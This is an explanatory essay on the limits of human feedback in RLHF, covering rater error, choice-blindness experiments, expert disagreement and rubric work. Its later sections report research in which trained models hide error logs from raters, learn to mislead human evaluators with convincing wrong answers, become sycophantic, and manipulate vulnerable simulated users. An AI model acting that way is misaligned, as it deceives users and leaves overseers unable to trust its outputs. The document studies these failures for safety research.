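Adding raters reduces random error but makes systematic error worse. Suppose five people judge which of two answers is correct, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. But if the wrong answer is better written and this misleads all five, each might be right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. With 101 raters, the majority would almost always be right in the first case and right about 2% of the time in the second.

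Most sets of questions probably contain some that most raters get right and some that mislead most of them. If raters are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 70%. A majority vote of five raters would get 79% of the questions right, but a vote of 101 would get only just over 75%, because the larger group would get nearly all the misleading questions wrong. A developer who knew only the 70% average could not tell that the extra raters were lowering accuracy.

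### How often raters agree

Developers seldom know the right answer, so they usually measure how often raters agree, which is a poor substitute for accuracy. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree 58% of the time. If a strong shared bias leaves each of them right only 10% of the time, they agree 82% of the time.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four samples, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired raters only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the hired raters were careless or consistently applied a different standard.

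A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained its raters more closely. The raters agreed with one another on 72% of choices between two summaries, and the researchers agreed among themselves on 73%. Taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is close to the 79% or so expected if everyone's errors were independent and all the choices were equally hard, so much of the disagreement was probably noise. These figures do not measure errors that the raters and researchers shared.

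When the researchers discussed the summaries with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have corrected oversights, though some may have deferred to their colleagues.

For newer datasets, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 after quality control and filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five ratings of each item, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the item if even those differed widely. They acknowledge that this contributed to the high figure, which reflects agreement among the ratings they kept more than how often people agree in general.

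### Disagreement over taste and values

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the disagreements that such filters remove. Not counting pairs on which nobody felt strongly, raters had conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. The researchers examined samples of these conflicting pairs by hand to see why the raters disagreed.

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Raters also disagreed about formatting, ambiguous requests and when a model should refuse. Factual mistakes and other errors contributed to only 14% of cases in the first dataset and 24% in the second. These percentages are approximate because a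 disagreement could have several causes and the researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify them.

A majority vote can correct rater mistakes only if there is a right answer. There may be none when one person wants a short reply and another wants a long one, or when people disagree about some questions of values. One prompt was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One model replied that there are none, while the other listed some. Two raters could read both replies carefully and still disagree about which is better, because they disagree about how to treat animals.

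Standard reward models tend to hide these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found that the models gave the favoured answer about as large an advantage when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual rating instead of just the majority's choice. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying contested pairs. Developers would still have to decide how to handle those pairs, for example by asking users what they prefer or adopting one policy for everyone.

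### How stable a person's preferences are

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred the same answer again in 17 of 29. The test was small, but it led the researchers to exclude slight preferences when they tested models.

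Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found some extreme cases of inconsistent rating. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello", a greeting with an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, but rated a reworded version at 0. Most raters were more consistent. When two prompts meant the same thing, 71% of the pairs of ratings differed by no more than 15 points, while 17% differed by more than 30.

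Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistencies don't cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make the combined ratings too lenient. But someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent, so the filter may partly be selecting strict raters. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models. They want developers to test whether ratings are stable, for example by repeating a few items, and do not call for an end to RLHF.

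### The choice-blindness experiment

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choices. The experiment follows earlier psychological studies in which people chose between two photographs of faces and often failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the one they had not chosen.

Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For half of the pairs, they then explained their choice on a page that showed only the answer they had supposedly chosen. For four of these pairs, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 participants missed all four of theirs.

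The participants may still have had real preferences. Their explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen in 69 cases, fitted the substitute in 42, and were too vague to match either in 71. Some participants may have noticed something odd and carried on. Ordinary rating systems don't reverse a choice after recording it, so 91% is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong.

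The experiment casts doubt on using written explanations to check ratings, as some developers do. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the answer substituted for it as specific and accurate, although that answer described Lucifer as a planet. Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

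To see whether AI judges would do better, Wu tried a similar trick on 15 language models. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, and the experimenter then referred to the other answer as the model's choice. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the models had stated their choice without giving reasons, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still almost always noticed that the claim was false.

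Open pressure was far more effective. When the experimenter said that the other answer was much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current systems. Developers can avoid this problem by not arguing with an AI judge after it has chosen.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate

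Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the labels. One measure of the damage was the reward margin, the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers in separate test pairs. Another was accuracy, the share of those pairs that the reward model ranked as the human raters had.

Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took about 33%. Accuracy changed much less, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong, 2.5 points at 20%, and 4.5 points at 30%.

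The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this difference. A reward gap of 2 means raters choose the favoured answer 88% of the time. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, the figure falls to about 73%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. The gap has halved, but the same answer still has the higher reward. Random mistakes therefore shrink the gap the reward model learns long before they reverse the ranking.

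Mistakes did more damage when they were concentrated on close calls than when they were random. Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, and the resulting reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original comparisons. Reversing the same number at random changed the ranking of only 20%. The close-call test was harsh, because raters who guessed would get about half of the close calls right, and getting all of them wrong would take a systematic error.

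### What happens when experts do the rating

Hiring experts can reduce the mistakes laypeople make, but it helps less when the experts disagree about what counts as a good answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The responses answered invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After a 90-minute joint training session, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm. They had a written description of what each score meant.

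The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 commonly count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53, which counts as fair. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those about ADHD.

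Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response acknowledged the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high scores only to responses that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In general, the lenient psychiatrist looked first for possible harm, the strict one stressed users' cultural background, and the third cared most about whether a response would encourage someone to seek help.

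The reliability figures may overstate the disagreement. A typical rating was only about half a point from the average of the three. The intraclass correlation can also be low when raters' scores are fairly close, because the responses are similar in quality. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot represent the profession. Still, the dispute about boundaries was clearly more than carelessness, and averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a score that neither psychiatrist would defend.

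The researchers doubt that more discussion would resolve such disputes, because someone would have to give up a reasonable professional view. They recommend recording each expert's approach before rating begins and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review. A developer could also decide whether its chatbot must give a reminder and instruct raters accordingly. This would not make the psychiatrists agree, but the ratings would be more consistent and it would be clear that the developer had settled the question.

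### What a judgment costs

Each of these remedies uses more human time. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked trained raters to choose between answers and then explain their reasons aloud while watching a replay of their session. The explanations helped a language model predict an individual rater's choices, with gains of up to 9.9 percentage points over a model that knew nothing about the rater. But they took more effort to collect than the choices alone.

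*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a comparison at $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months.

Professional judgment costs much more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 judgments of legal work from practising lawyers. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment, although many worked for free.

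Developers with a fixed budget must choose between more judgments and better ones. The summarisation team usually collected one rating per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. It also found that removing less confident ratings, or raters who agreed less with the researchers, did not improve the reward model. The Skywork team instead concluded that quality matters more than volume. People had fully verified only about 2% of its final training data, but that part produced most of the improvement.

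A reward model learns from many similar comparisons at once, so it can average out random mistakes even if each comparison is rated only once. When mistakes are random, rating three different pairs may improve the model more than rating one pair three times. Careful checking is probably more useful when the mistakes are all in the same direction, because more data of the same kind would reinforce them.

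Large developers can afford a great deal of human labour. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg report that the data company Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Will Depue's *A Stargate for Data* estimates total spending on data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year. These sums cover many kinds of data, so they don't show how much companies spend on ratings. They do suggest that the richest developers are less often short of money than of people with the right knowledge and enough time to use it.

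### Professionals who write grading criteria

Much of this demand is now for written criteria. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Josh Dzieza, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 people who do this work. Dzieza reports that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be very useful. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. There is no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to create one.

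The result is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a task should meet. One professional may write the rubric and another review it. Others use it to grade a chatbot's answers or to write an ideal answer. Companies sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that current models fail, so the workers must first invent a request that the model can't answer well.

Mercor, one of the main suppliers, pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals for this kind of work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put the two-year-old company's valuation at $10 billion, and Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that rates in the industry can reach $150 an hour or more.

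High pay doesn't guarantee careful work. Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed described growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as projects went on. One retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her questions harder for a chatbot, although the data companies forbid workers to use AI. A developer paying for independent human expertise may therefore get some AI output instead.

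### What written criteria fix and what they leave to judgment

Rubrics can reduce the expert time needed for grading. A lawyer might spend several hours writing one, but people or models can then use it to grade thousands of answers to the same task. A rubric also shows why an answer lost points, which a simple preference does not. And it can prevent some disagreements between raters over grades. If a rubric gives a point for reminding users that they are talking to an AI, two psychiatrists who disagree about the value of the reminder can still agree on whether an answer includes it.

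Criteria help less when they are vague. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of every score and still disagreed about boundaries. Someone also has to choose the criteria and decide how many points each is worth. A contract that meets 19 of 20 criteria could look excellent on a simple total, even if it leaves the client unprotected if the other side fails to pay. Experts may also recognise a strength or weakness that nobody thought to include in the criteria.

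Yang and colleagues tested two ways of grading work on 30 realistic legal tasks. They used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers either scored the work with rubrics that other legal experts had written or compared two pieces directly. The comparisons took less than half as long and reproduced the intended order much better. The rank correlation with that order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.908 across tasks for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons also did better when language models did the grading.

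The difference was smaller for individual judgments. Comparisons favoured the work meant to be better 66.9% of the time and rubrics did so 54.2% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Combining many judgments made the advantage look larger, as a majority vote would. The result also depends on the rubrics used and on the assumption that the prompts produced three levels of quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences in quality were realistic.

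This is evidence that a rubric can miss some of what its author knows, but it doesn't show that rubrics are worse for training. Yang and colleagues cite other work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based rewards. That makes sense, because the requirements of an instruction are fairly easy to list. Listing everything that makes a legal argument persuasive is harder, so a developer may still need to ask a lawyer which of two arguments is better.

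## Whether training exploits what raters cannot see

Suppose that 1 answer in 100 has a flaw that raters can't see, and that they rate these answers above all the others. This does little harm in a fixed collection of answers, because someone who picks one at random will get a flawed answer only 1% of the time. But training makes highly rated answers more likely, so it would make the flawed answers more common.

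The size of the effect depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If flawed answers that fool raters start at 1% of the output and earn 3 points more than the rest, their share rises to 17% when β is 1 and to 80% when β is 0.5. This increase occurs even if raters are no easier to fool than before.

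In an early example, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that raters watched the hand on video and sometimes believed it was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A hand moving at random would seldom have stopped in a position that looked like a grasp, so the mistake would have affected only a few comparisons. But once raters had rewarded that position, training made the hand return to it. A second camera could have exposed the mistake.

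### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases mathematically. In its model, raters see only an observation, such as a video or a log file. They form a belief about what probably happened and tend to choose whichever option has the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats their choices as judgments of what really happened, so even with unlimited comparisons, it learns how good the AI's behaviour looks to the raters and trains the AI to look good.

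Raters can overestimate some of an AI's behaviour and underestimate the rest, so the analysis averages the two errors separately. It then compares the AI that looks best to raters with the AI that is actually best, and defines two failures, neither of which requires the AI to intend anything. The AI that looks best shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the truly best AI, and it also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the truly best AI, but it is actually worse, typically because it gives up too much to display its good work.

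The main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages in the log that raters read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure that appears in the log is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because nobody knows to fix it. Not trying is worth 0. An agent that logs its errors is worth 2 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0.5.

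When the log contains nothing about the installation, raters can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, they value the missing entry at −0.5. The agent that hides errors then appears to score 2.75, more than the honest agent's 2, so training favours hiding. Honest logging scores higher only if raters put the chance of a hidden failure above 40%. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example, and the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their calculation predicted.

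Making raters more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent uses a setting that prints a long report nobody wants to read. If raters suspect that the agent skipped the installation when the log shows no trace of it, training favours printing the report, which is called overjustification. A PhD student similarly overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

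The central theorem applies when no AI is both truly the best and the best-looking. The AI that RLHF selects must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because how good an AI looks equals its true value plus the overestimation minus the underestimation. The best-looking AI looks better than the truly best one but has a lower true value, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less or both.

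The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and that training has unlimited data and finds the optimum. Lang and colleagues consider their assumption about raters optimistic, since real people are less consistent. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation. It does not establish how often the best-looking AI differs from the best one, or how much worse it is, so experiments are needed to find out.

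### Modelling what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could attribute each rating to the behaviour the raters thought they saw. For example, if a rater praised a robot hand that appeared to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it, the system would learn that the rater likes grasping.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulations with artificial raters whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while the corrected method found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It needed luck because ratings sometimes contain too little information. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Ratings of that log reveal only an average value for the two cases, so they can't rule out that raters strongly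 prefer having errors switched off. An agent trained with a perfect account of the raters' beliefs could therefore still learn to hide its failures.

People also don't hold beliefs about every step an AI takes. Lang and Forré therefore assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They model a rating as the sum of the features the rater believes are present, each weighted by how much the rater likes it. To work out those weights, developers would need to know which features raters use, how far each is really present, and how far raters believe it is present. The beliefs must also vary enough to separate the features. If raters think the hand moved smoothly in every clip where they think it grasped the ball, developers can't tell from the ratings which of the two they liked.

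Nobody could specify all this exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a rougher model of the rater is enough if it can represent everything the true one could and the ratings still determine the values. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but this proposal is preliminary and has no experimental support. A developer who can see that the hand missed the ball could give raters a better view instead. The method would be most valuable where an AI represents what happened more accurately than people can, but there developers would have to trust representations they could not fully check.

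### An experiment with human raters

When an answer is either right or wrong, overestimating it means accepting it when it is wrong. If training raises approval without raising correctness, raters must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program for a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Both models were small by 2024 standards. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples and then applied PPO, the algorithm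 OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

The team tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments on the same task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare AI answers. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

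The team then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the answers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each question, with the passage available, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

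RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but raters approved of their outputs more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
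| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. A few gullible raters can't explain it either, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up. The programmers also tried slightly harder after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on each program instead of 540.

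The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but after RLHF its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that raters write. In one example, only the program written after RLHF passed all the raters' own tests, though it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier program passed 58.3%.

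When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The team also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance in this study.

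### Faults in the training set-up

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and set out their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training on the questions, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model in training received only the start of the passage. GPT-4o, which the critics used to check these extracts, judged them insufficient for answering 86–88% of the questions. The model's accuracy was about 50% both before and after RLHF, the same as guessing.

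The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model and again found that reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, had it reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, the model could earn more reward by answering correctly, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but another of their tests casts doubt on that. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore also have made a difference. The researchers lacked the computing power to separate these causes, and they did not repeat the study with human raters.

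They also did not rerun the programming experiment. They found that the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They said they had never instructed a model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so, and argued that companies with less computing power also shorten texts. A reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice and that later papers had cited it as a natural example of misalignment.

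The critique seems right that the question-answering result does not show what ordinary RLHF does, because a competent developer would let the reward model see the passage. The result still shows that a model trained against a judge unable to check its claims became more convincing to people who could read the passage, though they had only three minutes. The programming result is stronger evidence, because the two simple tests used for the reward resembled what raters did. That reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one rater and another.

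How much this matters in practice depends on how often real raters, like the judge without the passage, lack information they need. Raters can usually see everything relevant when they rate a short reply to an everyday question, but when they rate an agent's summary of several hours' work, they may see very little of that work unless they have tools that help them check it.

### Whether preference data rewards agreement

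Research on sycophancy is closer to ordinary practice, because it can use comparisons that developers collected for training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or argument when users said they liked it. They often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

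To look for a cause, the team took 15,000 comparisons from a published Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

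However, agreement is often appropriate. An assistant should agree with a user who correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader that also assessed whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time.

Researchers at Meta found only a weak overall preference for agreement with the user. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

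When the user was wrong, raters' preference for agreement varied between datasets. On invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Anthropic's raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery. Developers can also act on this variation by choosing their raters and instructions and by checking which kinds of claim their data covers.

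### How optimisation enlarges a weak preference

A weak preference can have a large effect once a model trains on it. Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.36 in the Bradley–Terry model. But if β is 0.1 and two answers are otherwise equally good, ideal training multiplies the odds of the more agreeable one by about 37. In practice, other qualities compete with agreement, and a good reward model may learn to reward agreement only when the user is right.

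Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user, and falls if they earn a lower one. Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter most, so a few highly rated sycophantic answers can make sycophancy rise even if agreeing answers earn less on average. The change also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never endorses the false belief.

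Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Because the model was told to write both kinds of answer, this figure describes the reward models, not how often an assistant would agree without being told to.

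The team then had a model write several answers to each question without such instructions, and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model can therefore make an assistant more honest on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, and an overall average could hide the increase in sycophancy.

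Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, and prove that it changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. They have not tested the penalty in training. Using it would require a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and agreement is difficult to detect when it is only implied. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

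### Training on users' own ratings

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy gets worse when users rate answers to their own questions, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues is good evidence about paid raters, but accept that training on user feedback has already led real products to mislead people. OpenAI had added user ratings to the reward used to train its sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025.

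In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

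A model can raise its average rating by manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose these are 2% of users, and manipulation raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 1. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating by 0.92 points, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.06. Training will therefore favour targeting them if a conversation contains enough clues about who is vulnerable. A developer who reads a random sample of conversations will then see good behaviour in almost all of them.

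Extra safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some of the experiments, but backfired in others and sometimes made the manipulation subtler. The users were simulated, so the results are better evidence of what behavior training can produce than of how many real people would be vulnerable to it.

Newer models are still sycophantic, but human ratings are not the only cause. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported testing 14 models on messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. They also trained a small Llama model against an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the judge's criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down. A developer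 who stopped using human ratings would still face both effects.

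## Whether ratings given now miss later consequences

A rater who can see everything an AI did may still not know what the consequences will be. People usually rate an answer before they act on it, so the rating reflects the consequences they expect, which is why critics call human feedback short-sighted.

When raters judge an answer before its consequences are known, the answer itself can change what they expect to happen. A chatbot that calls a product perfect tends to get a better rating than one that admits a drawback, whether or not the product is good. Random errors in raters' predictions would mostly cancel out, but these errors consistently favor answers that raise expectations. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, which is often easier than improving outcomes. A second camera could help raters see whether a robot hand had grasped a ball,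 but extra observation at the time of rating can't show them whether a customer will regret a purchase next month.

### Showing raters the outcome first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping assistant. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, none on sale has it, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. For illustration, count a suitable purchase as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. An honest chatbot tells the customer not to buy, which is worth 0. A dishonest one says a certain television has 8K. If the customer is 90% sure this is true, buying it seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A customer who rates the chatbots at that moment will prefer the dishonest one, although the purchase is really worth −1.

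The Princeton team calls the value that the customer expects the foresight value, and contrasts it with a hindsight value. In simplified notation:

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s given z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s given w)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one where the television has 8K, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U is the benefit the customer gets by acting on that state of mind when the world is in state s. The variable b represents the customer's beliefs, and P is the prediction of a simulator that uses separate information, w. In the foresight value, z affects both what the customer does and what the customer expects to happen. In the hindsight value, z affects only what the customer does, so a lie can still produce a sale but can't make the sale look like a success.

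In the method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer with a fixed requirement talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy anything. A world model then predicts the result of that decision. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the customer learns about the item they bought but not about the others. The customer goes through the same process at a second shop and says which shop's service was more satisfactory. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. Simulating the outcomes avoids waiting for real ones or letting real people make bad purchases.

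The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. Developers can arrange this by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the simulator gets 20% of outcomes wrong, the unsuitable television will seem worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than buying nothing. The chatbot would gain from lying only if the simulator were wrong about that television more than half the time.

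A simulator may be wrong about some products much more often than others. If it consistently overrates one brand, the chatbot can earn a higher reward by steering customers towards that brand. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator stops the chatbot from influencing the prediction, but the chatbot can still exploit the simulator's consistent mistakes.

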